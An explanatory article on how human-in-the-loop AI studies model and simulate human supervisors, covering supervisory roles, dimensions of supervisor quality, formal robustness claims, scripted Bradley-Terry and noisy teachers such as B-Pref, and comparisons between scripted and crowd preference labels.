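# How human-in-the-loop AI studies model, recruit and simulate their human supervisors

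## Human supervisors in AI experiments and what robustness to their quality means

In human-in-the-loop AI, a person helps train an AI system or monitors it while it runs. For example, an operator steers a robot arm through a movement so that the robot can learn it. Paid raters pick the better of two chatbot replies, and a company trains its chatbot on their choices. A programmer approves or refuses the commands that a coding agent proposes. The supervisor is the person, or the stand-in for a person, whose demonstrations, corrections, preferences, verdicts or checks steer or vet the system.

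Human supervisors make mistakes, contradict themselves and get tired. Some researchers who propose a new method say that it is robust to these problems. But "robust" can mean several things, and an experiment that supports the claim in one sense may be irrelevant to it in another.

### Five supervisory jobs

A human supervisor's most direct job is to demonstrate the task. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms to do chores such as inserting a USB plug or hanging a decorative knot on a hook. Before training, an operator showed the robot each chore 20 times. The experiments also included a second job, taking over control. Once the robot was practising by itself, the operator could press a foot pedal and steer the arm when it went wrong. Correcting every small slip left the robot too reliant on help, so Zhao and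 colleagues wrote a procedure for when operators should intervene.

Comparing takes less skill. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot whose owner prefers today's arrangement of the pillows to the last one. The owner can say so without knowing how to steer a robot. A supervisor who judges gives a verdict on a single answer or argument, as when a nurse reads a chatbot's advice on a drug dose and marks it safe or unsafe. Judging becomes hard when the system knows more than the judge. "Sandwiching" experiments reproduce this gap by giving non-experts questions whose answers experts can check.

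The fifth job is monitoring an agent at work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that under manual review, originally the default setting, the coding agent Claude Code asks its user for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. Supervising coding agents involves more than approving commands, and *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) divides it into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing things by hand and updating the agent's assets.

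### How the input reaches the system

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions based on what it observes. Training changes the policy, and human input can contribute to that change directly or indirectly.

Imitation is the more direct way to learn from human input. A program stores what the demonstrator saw and did, then adjusts the policy until it produces similar actions in similar situations. Comparisons and verdicts contain no action to copy, so they are used to train a reward model instead. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and receives a number, the reward, for how well it did. Nobody can write down a formula for that number when the task is tidying a room or answering a question tactfully, so the reward model estimates it from human choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline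 for chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot towards responses that the reward model scores highly. People can then compare the chatbot's new responses, and the process repeats.

Training a chatbot with a reward model gives a supervisor's errors an extra chance to do damage, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues this for raters whose state while rating biases their judgement. If the bias consistently favours a certain style of wording, the reward model may learn to reward that style, and the chatbot may then use it more.

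Takeovers can be used for both routes at once. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm estimates how much the operator's actions vary in each situation. It keeps the robot close to imitation when the actions are consistent and lets the reward guide it when they vary widely, as they do when the knot nears the hook. *GAINS* (2026) similarly models the operator's decision to step in as partly random and dependent on what the operator sees and what has happened so far, since tired people do not step in at the same point every time.

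Monitoring often involves no model training. Each decision allows or blocks a single command, so a careless monitor can do immediate harm that later data can't average out.

### Five dimensions of supervisor quality

Accuracy is how often the supervisor's input is right for the situation, but it can mislead. If 99 in 100 commands were harmless, a user who approved everything without looking would be 99% accurate but would catch none of the harmful ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. This does not prove that they are inattentive, since most prompts are probably for routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges.

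Better evidence on attention comes from a survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. These are self-reports, but they suggest that the same person can review an agent's code carefully and still approve its actions carelessly.

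A consistent supervisor gives the same answer when shown the same case twice. Ghafouri and colleagues examined consistency in two sets of human ratings and found that the inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. But a consistent rater can be wrong. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any repeat test without measuring what the researchers intended.

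Availability is how often the supervisor responds, and delay is how long the response takes. Both matter most when the system keeps moving while it waits. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, point out that late advice may be applied to the wrong state, so that criticism meant for one action is assigned to a later action that was fine. On real robots, supervisors must watch constantly to be ready to take over, and Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, list fatigue, latency and cost among the limits on how long such training can run.

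Systematic bias is error that consistently goes in one direction. How much a given bias hurts depends on what the person is asked to do. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) makes this point using simulated people who give demonstrations, make comparisons and press an emergency stop. For example, someone who misjudges how a robot will respond to the controls may demonstrate badly but still compare two finished recordings well.

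Bias is also the main reason two supervisors with equal accuracy can have very different effects. If five raters each get 80% of comparisons right and their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right about 94% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, such as preferring a longer answer that is wrong, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and a reward model can learn to score longer answers higher.

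*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) shows the same thing in training. In its experiments, a weaker AI model takes the supervisor's place and labels examples for a stronger one, the student. The researchers built sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error. The student became substantially more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but when they followed a pattern it could easily reproduce, it reproduced them and gained little. In an extreme version, the researchers put the supervisor's opinion into the prompt. The student then closed about 0.2% of the gap between its supervisor and a student that had learned from correct answers, compared with around 20% on the original tasks.

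In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) give a mathematical account for students that learn linearly. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average squared error, 5, leave the student with an error of either 3 or 6, depending on whether the student can represent the direction in which the supervisors err most. If it cannot, training filters that error out and the student ends up better than its supervisors. Otherwise, the student inherits the error and ends up worse. A supervisor's value therefore depends partly on the student, and a study that reports only its supervisors' accuracy omits something that can decide the result.

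### Three robustness claims

Let J(m, q) be the average performance of method m under supervisor quality q, over repeated runs on the same task with the same training budget. Here q combines all five dimensions of supervisor quality, so any one experiment measures J at a few of the many possible values of q.

Bignold and colleagues measured how the accuracy and availability of advice affected learning in Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to reach the top. A script acted as the supervisor, approving every action that pushed the car the way it was already moving and disapproving of the opposite action. They set the script's accuracy and availability to six levels each, from 0% to 100%, which gave 36 simulated supervisors, and ran 100 experiments with each. A little accurate advice sped up learning a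 great deal, with diminishing returns after that. Less accurate advice made performance drop quickly, most of all at 40% accuracy, where the advice was wrong more often than right. The learner could not tell the script's approval from its ordinary reward, so it could not recover while the bad advice continued.

With J in hand, "method m is robust to supervisor quality" splits into three claims:

- **Flatness.** Over a stated range of q, the highest and lowest values of J(m, q) differ by no more than a stated margin.
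- **Floor.** For every q in the range, J(m, q) is at least J₀, the performance of the same system with no supervisor.
- **Relative robustness.** When quality falls from q₁ to q₂, J(m, q) falls by less than J(m′, q) does for a rival method m′.

The most natural reading of "robust" is that performance stays flat as supervisor quality varies. A method that ignores its supervisor is perfectly flat but may be useless, so a claim of flatness should also report the level of performance.

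The floor claim, that a suboptimal teacher should not harm the student's final performance, matters most to anyone deciding whether to involve a person at all. Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*, list it among the goals of teaching a reinforcement learner. They also note that the optimal policy stays the same if the student eventually stops receiving advice, but this guarantee is partial because a badly advised student may not reach that policy in the time it has. In the Mountain Car grid, the floor is the condition with 0% availability, which is equivalent to having no supervisor.

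Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method depends less on near-optimal interventions than a pure imitation method does. They had one skilled and one unskilled operator train a robot to push a T-shaped block, a task that took the skilled operator 99 steps on average and the unskilled one 125. Late in training, their method had an average success rate of around 74% across the two operators, compared with 63% for the imitation method, whose lower confidence bound could drop to 40%. This is the right kind of comparison for their conclusion, but it covers only two people and one task, and step count measures only part of an operator's skill.

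A toy example shows how the claims can differ. Method A scores 90 with expert supervisors and 80 with novices, while method B scores 95 with experts and 60 with novices. A loses 10 points and B loses 35, so A is relatively more robust. The 25-point difference between those losses is the interaction effect, the amount by which one method's advantage over the other changes depending on who supervises. A counts as flat under a 10-point margin but not under a 5-point margin.

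These four scores are not enough to test the floor claim, which also requires the unsupervised system's score. If that score is 70, A stays above the floor, but B does worse with novices than with no supervisor. If it is 85, A also falls below the floor, even though it is still the more robust of the two.

Although A is more robust, which method is better depends on the mix of supervisors. Experts score 5 points higher with B, while novices score 20 points higher with A. If each supervisor's score counts equally, the methods tie at 88 when 80% of supervisors are experts, and B scores higher above that share. A study that recruited only experts would therefore favor B without revealing how much worse novices do with it.

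### Scripts, language models and people

To estimate J at more than one or two points, researchers need many supervisors, or many repetitions with the same one. They get these from three sources.

Scripted supervisors are cheap, fast and repeatable. The Mountain Car study needed 3,600 training runs, which would be impractical with volunteers. People also learn the task and lose interest as they go, so the same person supervises the tenth run differently from the first. A script carries nothing over between runs, and the researcher sets its accuracy, which means deciding what level to use. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) adds adjustable noise to simulated ratings, comparisons and demonstrations, and calls for studies with people to find out how much noise would be appropriate.

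Language models can do tasks that are hard to reduce to a rule, such as judging an essay or answering a question in ordinary words. They cost less than people and work at any hour. They can also replace people in experiments that nobody can yet run with people. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the weak supervisor stands in for humans who will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. But a model's errors have their own pattern, and the paper says that such studies ultimately need to capture the structure of human errors.

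Researchers recruit people for realism, but people are slow and expensive, and they vary in ways that make methods hard to compare. Taylor and colleagues, who had used partly trained agents in place of human advisers, write that it is unclear when results from such automated teachers carry over to people. They cite earlier work in which non-roboticists and roboticists taught a robot by keyboard in significantly different ways, which affected how well some of the algorithms performed.

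## Scripted teachers: supervisors simulated by a rule

A scripted teacher is a supervisor simulated by a fixed rule, usually one that reads the task's true reward. Researchers use it most in preference-based reinforcement learning, where an agent trains on a reward function inferred from choices between pairs of its behaviours. The agent receives only the script's choices during training, and researchers then use the true reward to score what it learned. They could not do this with a human teacher, whose idea of good behaviour is not written down.

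### From a perfect oracle to a fallible teacher

Suppose a simulated robot is learning to walk and the script must compare two short clips of its movement. The script adds up the true reward over each clip to get the clip's return. A perfect oracle always prefers the clip with the higher return, however small the difference. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) considered tests with such a teacher unrealistic and built a benchmark around teachers with human-like failings.

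The usual first step is to let chance into the choice. If clips A and B have returns R_A and R_B, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the teacher prefers A:

P(A over B) = exp(βR_A) / (exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_A − R_B)))

Researchers also call this teacher Boltzmann-rational, after a physics formula of the same form. The parameter β sets how rational the teacher is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches the perfect oracle. If the returns are 10 and 9, the teacher picks the better clip 73% of the time at β = 1 and 52.5% of the time at β = 0.1. With a gap of 5 instead of 1, the β = 1 teacher is right more than 99% of the time, so it makes mistakes mostly when the returns are close.

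β means little without the scale of the reward. If the task's designer had multiplied every reward by ten, the returns would be 100 and 90, and the β = 1 teacher would almost never err. B-Pref's noisy teacher has β = 1 on every task, so it could err often on one and almost never on another. The teacher's error rate is more informative than β and easier to compare with a person's.

Lee and colleagues then added four more failings. For each pair of clips, their script works through these steps:

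1. If neither clip's return reaches a threshold, it skips the question, as a person might when both clips are hopeless.
2. If the two returns are nearly equal, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise it chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, but it can give more weight to the end of each clip, to imitate a short-sighted viewer. The reward k steps before the end is multiplied by γ^k, so at γ = 0.9 a moment ten steps back counts for about 35% of its value.
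4. With probability ε, it reverses its choice by mistake.

In the same example, the teacher with β = 1 and ε = 0.1 answers correctly if it picks the better option and its answer is not flipped, or if it picks the worse option and its answer is flipped. The probability of a correct answer is 0.9 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 26.9%, or 68.5%.

Lee and colleagues changed one setting of the oracle at a time to see what each failing did alone. They trained two learning algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per condition. Both algorithms often did badly when the teacher chose at β = 1 or flipped 10% of its answers. Skips and ties, where the teacher rates two clips as about equal, did much less harm. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, they helped more than perfect labels did.

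Error rates don't distinguish mistakes caused by β from those caused by ε, but the two pose different problems. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that a Bradley-Terry teacher (β) errs on close comparisons, while a flipping teacher (ε) errs on easy and hard ones alike. The Bradley-Terry teacher also suits the learner unusually well, because PEBBLE, PrefPPO and most related methods fit their reward models by assuming that the teacher follows the Bradley-Terry formula.

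Flips break this assumption. For example, if clip A is better than B and B is better than C, an oracle that flips 10% of its answers prefers A to B with odds of 9 to 1, and B to C with the same odds. Under the Bradley-Terry formula the odds multiply, so it should prefer A to C with odds of 81 to 1, or about 99% of the time, but it does so only 90% of the time. No reward function reproduces all three preference rates, although the ranking of the clips is still right.

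### Why random mistakes average out

The ranking survives for a simple reason. Let p be the chance that the teacher chooses the better option before any flip, and q the chance afterwards. Then

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

and subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

If p is above one half and ε is below one half, q is also above one half, so the teacher still picks the better option more often than not. Flips only reduce the margin above one half, which in the example falls from 23 percentage points to 18.5. If the learner asked the same question 101 times and took the majority answer, it would still be right more than 99.9% of the time. Learners rarely repeat a question, but a reward model gets much the same effect by pooling many similar comparisons.

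Random flips increase the number of labels needed for a given level of confidence. That number grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so it is about 1.6 times as high at ε = 0.1 as with no flips, 6 times at 0.3 and 25 times at 0.4. When labels are limited, random flips can therefore seriously impair learning, as they did in B-Pref.

Pooling does not remove a shared bias, as the example of the five raters showed. Suppose the teacher favors smooth movement and so adds two points to its score for the worse clip. The better clip still scores 10, but the worse one now scores 11, and at β = 1 the teacher picks the better clip only 27% of the time. Further questions will only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong ranking. The learner cannot detect the bias either, because a reward function that includes the smoothness bonus fits the answers perfectly, so they look as consistent as an unbiased teacher's.

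If a method still works when a scripted teacher's labels are flipped at random, it can learn from labels that each carry less information. To the extent that people's errors are biased in the same direction from one question to the next, this is weak evidence that the method would work with human teachers.

A form of the same condition appears in the theory of learning from corrections. In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) let a robot learn from several kinds of input, including replacement actions, comparisons and instructions such as "avoid doors". They assume that the action favoured by the feedback closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the robot's action and the best one. The robot's total excess loss over T rounds then grows no faster than √T/α, so weak hints slow its learning. The guarantee does not cover feedback that favours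 a worse action than the robot's own, since no positive α describes it.

Schmittle and colleagues add that α cannot be calculated in practice. They tested the method with scripted teachers, such as one whose goal was to keep a small robotic car away from doors, because a script let them measure the hidden loss. Nobody could check directly whether the assumption held for a human teacher.

Their review of earlier work also describes a preference learner by Christiano and colleagues that assumed people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of random answers are right, so this corresponds to an ε of only 0.05.

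### Errors that depend on the comparison

The formula for q uses the same ε for every comparison. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced ε with a function N(A, B), the probability that the teacher flips its answer for that pair. If N exceeds one half for some pairs, more labels on those pairs reinforce the wrong preference, even when the teacher is usually right about other pairs.

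Several versions of N imitate mistakes a human might plausibly make. One makes flips more likely when two clips look alike. Another ties flips to differences in torque, the turning force at the robot's joints, on the theory that violent movement is hard to judge. A third flips every answer on the pairs the learner's reward model is least certain about and no others, so at an overall error rate of 10%, it is always wrong about the least certain tenth of the pairs and right about the rest.

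Li and colleagues trained three simulated robots with RIME, a method built to detect and correct flipped labels. They set error rates from 10% to 40% and averaged the results over five runs. When 30% of labels were wrong, the running robot HalfCheetah reached an average return of 473 under random flips but only 182 when the flips targeted uncertain pairs. At 40%, the average returns were 309 and 2.

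The two-legged Walker often showed the opposite. With 30% of labels wrong, it scored 363 under random flips and 625 when the flips depended on torque. Li and colleagues suggest that errors sharing an obvious feature are easier for RIME to detect. They also explain that confusing similar clips can be fairly harmless because such clips tend to earn similar rewards.

Their results cover eight structured error patterns, each at four error rates. Average return was lower than with random flips at the same rate in 30 of the 32 cases for HalfCheetah, 24 for the four-legged Quadruped and 11 for Walker. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The results do not show that structured errors are always worse, but at the same error rate, learning ranged from normal to none depending on where the errors fell.

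RIME's results also show the risk of designing for one kind of error. Li and colleagues compared it with three preference learners with no special defence against wrong labels. RIME was not the best of the four in 94% of conditions for HalfCheetah, 63% for Walker and 56% for Quadruped.

### Advisers with several adjustable traits

Bignold and colleagues varied the scripted teacher's accuracy and availability in Mountain Car, and they also describe how to script other traits. Randomly delaying some rewards imitates slow reactions. Restricting the script to one region of the environment imitates partial knowledge, and raising the probability of praise imitates an adviser who would rather encourage than criticise.

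To simulate a teacher's preconceptions, they suggest using a partly trained agent. If two routes to a goal are equally good but the agent has learned to favour one, it will push its student towards that one. Its mistakes recur in the same situations, as a biased person's would, and nobody has to script them by hand. But these mistakes depend on when the agent's training stopped, which may have little to do with what confuses people.

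Bignold and colleagues acknowledge that all these advisers require at least part of the solution to be known in advance. The advisers can help test a method on an old problem but cannot supervise learning on a new one.

Measurements from a small experiment with people could be used to set such traits. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) asked 20 university students with no experience of machine learning to advise an agent in Mountain Car. Ten judged the agent's last action as good or bad, and ten told it which way to accelerate next. All of them first heard an explanation of the best strategy. They had half a second per step to respond, but could adjust this limit and stop whenever they liked. Because the best action in each state is known, the researchers could score every piece of advice.

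Students who recommended actions were almost twice as accurate as those who judged them, a difference far too large to be chance. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the judges were right at most slightly more than half the time, which is close to the accuracy at which the formula for q stops offering any protection. Students who recommended actions also gave advice at nearly twice the rate, but with ten people per group this could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

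Delay probably caused much of the inaccuracy. It would have hurt the judges most, since an untrained agent has probably switched to a different action by the time a verdict arrives. A late "go left" is usually still correct, because the best direction seldom changes from one step to the next. The recommenders' errors clustered in the middle of the valley, where the best direction does change. On average, 66% of the judges' verdicts were positive, and even the most critical student praised more often than not.

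All the students knew the strategy, but their accuracy depended on what the researchers asked them to do, how fast the agent moved and where it was. A scripted teacher with one fixed error rate would not reproduce any of these effects.

Huang, Aronson and Short (2024), in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*, combined several such traits in one model. It starts from a perfect oracle that answers "good" or "bad" and modifies it along five dimensions:

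| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Frequency | How much feedback the teacher gives per action |
| Delay | How long the teacher takes to react |
| Strictness | How good an action must be to earn approval |
| Bias | How far the teacher leans towards praise or criticism |
| Accuracy | The share of actions that receive correct feedback |

The accuracy and frequency dimensions overlap because accuracy counts an action without feedback as a failure. A teacher who comments on half the actions and is always right scores 50%. A teacher who comments on every action by tossing a coin scores about the same, though that feedback carries no information. Comparing people with this model therefore requires looking at accuracy and frequency together.

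Huang and colleagues first varied one dimension at a time in a simple simulation where an agent learns to drive a taxi around a grid. Less frequent, slower or less accurate feedback slowed learning. Bias made little difference unless the teacher gave no criticism at all. The agent did worse as the teacher became less strict and more willing to approve second-rate actions, and with a lenient enough teacher it could not learn the task.

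They then recruited 24 people on a university campus and analysed the data of 22. The participants watched a robot arm try to trap a small rolling robot under a cup, and pressed one button for good actions and another for bad. About half did not respond to every action, and all took time to react. About 90% leaned slightly towards praise. Most were also more lenient than the oracle, which approves only the best action. Huang and colleagues suggest that people recognise several ways to do a task, and may also want to be kind to the robot.

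Finally, the participants moved sliders until the simulated teacher behaved as they thought they had. Their estimates of their own bias matched the measured values fairly well (a correlation of 0.63), but their estimates of delay, strictness and accuracy had no significant relationship to the measured values. Eight of the 22 participants put their accuracy at 99% or higher, and seven thought they had reacted within a hundredth of a second. Self-reports are therefore a poor way to set most of a script's parameters.

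The model also holds each teacher's traits fixed. One participant reported forgiving the robot's failed catches at first and then punishing them more as it improved, a strategy that no single strictness setting can represent. Huang and colleagues leave modeling such changes to future work, along with testing whether a learner tuned to their model does better with real teachers.

### The case against Boltzmann humans

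*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a proof that justifies the Boltzmann formula by the principle of maximum entropy. Of all the ways of choosing that achieve a given average reward, the Boltzmann distribution is the most random, so it assumes the least beyond that average. This makes it a reasonable guess about a person when nothing else is known about them, but doesn't show that it describes people accurately.

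In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) object that the Boltzmann model treats people as noisy but unbiased, and as always the same. They argue that a realistic model must be personal, contextual and dynamic. What someone can judge reliably depends on their expertise. A doctor might check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. Anyone's energy and motivation can also change during a session.

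The existing formula could accommodate some of this by giving each person their own β and letting it fall as they tire. But no positive β produces a bias, because the teacher still favours the better option in every comparison. The objection about bias is therefore more fundamental, since adjusting the noise does not answer it.

Bias matters most when researchers use the formula to infer what someone wants from what they do. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, it cannot recover the right reward from behaviour alone. The paper proposes a model that allows for systematic mistakes and adapts to an individual over a short episode. This model predicted human behaviour better in the paper's experiments. The argument is too strong as a general rule, because the flipping teacher described earlier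 does not fit the Boltzmann formula but still preserves the ranking. It does hold when a person likes smooth movement and the learner mistakes that taste for the goal.

B-Pref was an attempt to do better, and Lindner and El-Assady call it a promising step. But they object that the flaws it gives its simulated teachers are based neither on data on people nor on research on cognitive biases. The 10% flip rate and the 0.9 discount are round numbers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that possibly none of their teachers exactly matches real behaviour, and suggest combining several flaws in one teacher.

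The case for simple scripts is that they are cheap and repeatable, and let a researcher change one fault at a time. Lindner and El-Assady concede that simple models keep learning tractable and that realistic ones will probably make learning harder. They also hope for better simulations, so that researchers can test small changes without running a user study each time.

So the two sides disagree more about what a simulation can prove than about whether to use one. A script with a ten-step delay is the right way to test which of two algorithms tolerates that delay better, even if the script is otherwise unlike a person. But a claim that an algorithm is robust to human supervisors also needs evidence that the script's faults resemble human faults in kind and size.

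### What recent papers use

Simulated teachers, or oracles, were already common in robot learning when Huang and colleagues reviewed 18 papers, most of them from 2020 to 2022. Thirteen of the papers used a simulated teacher, usually a single perfect one. Ten of those thirteen also ran tests with people, and eleven of the 18 acknowledged some difference between simulated and human teachers.

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 still use a perfect oracle. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) generates its preference labels from the hidden true reward to keep its experiments controlled and reproducible. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) does the same for its tests on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The teacher in those tests always prefers the clip with the higher total reward, so they don't measure robustness to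 the teacher's mistakes.

When researchers do add mistakes, they tend to take them from B-Pref. *Residual Reward Models* uses B-Pref's Bradley-Terry teacher and a version of the oracle that flips 10% or 15% of its answers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates 30 users who want different things from a walking robot, such as a steady posture or low energy use. Its method sorts these users into groups and trains one policy for each group. Unlike a single oracle, this setup allows two users to disagree without either being wrong.

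The errors in that study are more conventional. For each label, the script picks one of five B-Pref failings at random, and together these alter 16% or 28% of the labels. Kim and colleagues say researchers often add such noise to make studies with scripted teachers more credible. Their method kept most of its advantage at both error rates, and they conclude that it stays robust when feedback is sparse and noisy. But because the script draws a new failing for each label, no simulated user has a lasting fault, such as always being short-sighted. This makes each user's errors closer to random, and pooling labels within a group is well suited to removing random errors. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real human preferences to future work.

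*PrefMoE* (2026) trains on existing crowdsourced labels instead of a scripted teacher for its walking and maze tasks. These labels contain the crowd's real errors, including biases that no researcher thought to script. But a fixed set of labels records only one level of supervisor quality, so the researchers cannot test how the results would change if the same crowd were more careful or more tired.

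## How results from scripted teachers compare with results from people

Researchers can compare a scripted teacher with human teachers in three ways. They can check whether the script and the people choose the same clip from each pair. They can train one agent on the scripted labels and another on the human labels, then check whether the agents get similar scores. Or they can train agents with several methods and check whether the method that does best with scripted labels also does best with human ones.

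Comparing scores and comparing rankings can give different answers. If every method loses ten points when people replace the script, the ranking stays the same. If a method that led its rival by two points loses three and the rival loses none, the two swap places even though the scores hardly change. An engineer who wants to know how well a robot will work when its owner teaches it needs the scores to carry over from the script to people, while a researcher choosing between two algorithms needs only the ranking to.

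### Scores with human and scripted labels

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made an influential early comparison of the scores of agents taught by people and by a scripted teacher. They trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the true reward. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds. On the robot tasks, the agents learned either from 700 human labels or from 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from a perfect oracle.

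Training agents on different numbers of oracle labels shows how efficient human labels are by comparison. If 700 human labels train an agent about as well as 350 oracle labels, each human label is half as efficient. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient. In the Atari games, 5,500 human labels often trained agents about as well as 3,300 oracle labels.

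Feedback from people worked better than feedback from the scripted teacher on Ant, a task in which a four-legged robot learns to move. People were told to prefer clips where the robot was standing upright, and this helped the robot learn more than the bonus for staying upright in the task's own reward. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and their agent beat one trained on the game's real score. In Qbert, the agent taught by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

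These results are suggestive at best about any single task. Each human result comes from one training run, while the oracle results are averages of three or five. A researcher, rather than a contractor, labelled two of the robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues also removed the penalty for large torques from the robot tasks, because people cannot see torque in a video. This was sensible, but it eliminated a known source of disagreement between people and the reward.

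Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* A simulated two-legged robot had to learn to stand, walk or run. For each task, the researchers trained one agent on labels from a crowd, one on labels from a perfect oracle and one directly on the true reward. The first two agents received 100 labels in each of ten rounds, with the last round at step 190,000 of 500,000. Fifty people judged each pair of clips for the crowd labels, and the majority answer became the label. They could choose either clip, call a tie or say that they couldn't tell, and the researchers discarded pairs where most people couldn't tell.

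The scores below are normalised returns, which are the agent's return divided by the return of the agent trained on the true reward. A score of 1 means the two agents did equally well.

| Stage of training | Teacher | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round of labels | Crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average up to the last round | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
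| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average after the last round | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The crowd did better at first, the two were level on average until the labels stopped, and the oracle did better after that, especially on standing. The early figure of 1.01 for running means that the robot did as well as one trained on the true reward for the same short time, not that it could run after 100 labels.

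The crowd and the oracle judged the same clips only in the first round, because all the agents had behaved identically until then. After that, each agent followed its own reward model and produced different behaviour for its teacher to judge, so later differences reflect the clips as well as the labels.

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the crowd's early advantage came from ties. An untrained robot mostly flails, and one clip of flailing may earn slightly more reward than another. The oracle always picked one clip as better, and its label did not show by how much. The crowd often called a tie, which gives the learner a signal that the two clips are about equally good.

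Scripted and human labels also gave similar scores on most tasks in a newer paper, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes VOTP, a method that starts from about ten labelled pairs and extends those labels to thousands of similar-looking ones. Across seven datasets of recorded robot behaviour, the average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. Most of the difference came from one dataset of a walking robot, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. On the other six, the averages were 73.7 and 72.9.

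However, the seven datasets exclude an eighth, for a hopping robot, which Luu and colleagues used with human labels throughout their main experiments. They did so because scripted labels, even in large numbers, had been ineffective for the methods they compared. VOTP scored 91.1 on this dataset with human labels. If its score with scripted labels were below about 69, the average over all eight datasets would be higher with human labels.

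In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected crowd labels on a larger scale, for 30 tasks. Agents trained on these labels performed competitively with those trained on carefully designed rewards. But Yuan and colleagues first filtered the labels twice to remove poor ones, so the result reflects better supervision than the same crowd's unfiltered labels would provide.

### Agreement between the labels

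In the first round of Metcalf and colleagues' experiment, the crowd's majority label matched the oracle's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Yet the agents trained on the two sets of labels had the closest scores on running, where the labels matched least often, so labels can differ on many pairs and still produce similar agents.

This is partly because a matching rate treats all disagreements alike. The oracle never called a tie, so every tie from the crowd counted as a mismatch, even if the two clips earned almost the same reward. Such a mismatch does little harm to learning, but a disagreement about clips with very different rewards does much more because it teaches the learner to prefer clearly worse behaviour.

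When people disagree with the task's reward, they are not always making a mistake. *Residual Reward Models* recruited five volunteers for a small test and showed them each clip's return to help with close calls. In some pairs, most of the volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower return, because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Preference learning is meant to capture such judgements, but they count as errors when an experiment scores agents by the task's reward.

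In most comparisons between scripted teachers and people, including Metcalf and colleagues', the scores alone don't show whether people judged badly or wanted something else. Metcalf and colleagues scored every agent with the same reward that the oracle used for its labels. If the crowd had a slightly different idea of good walking, an agent that learned it perfectly would still have lost points. Researchers could check by asking new people which of the finished agents they prefer.

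### Why the crowd fell behind

Metcalf and colleagues' main explanation is that clips become harder to compare as the agent improves. Early on, one clip may show the robot upright and the other show it on the floor. Later, both show passable walking, and their returns are close. An oracle still ranks these close pairs correctly every time, but people make most of their mistakes on them if they err like a Bradley-Terry teacher. The learner can therefore still learn something from an oracle's late comparisons, but very little from a person's.

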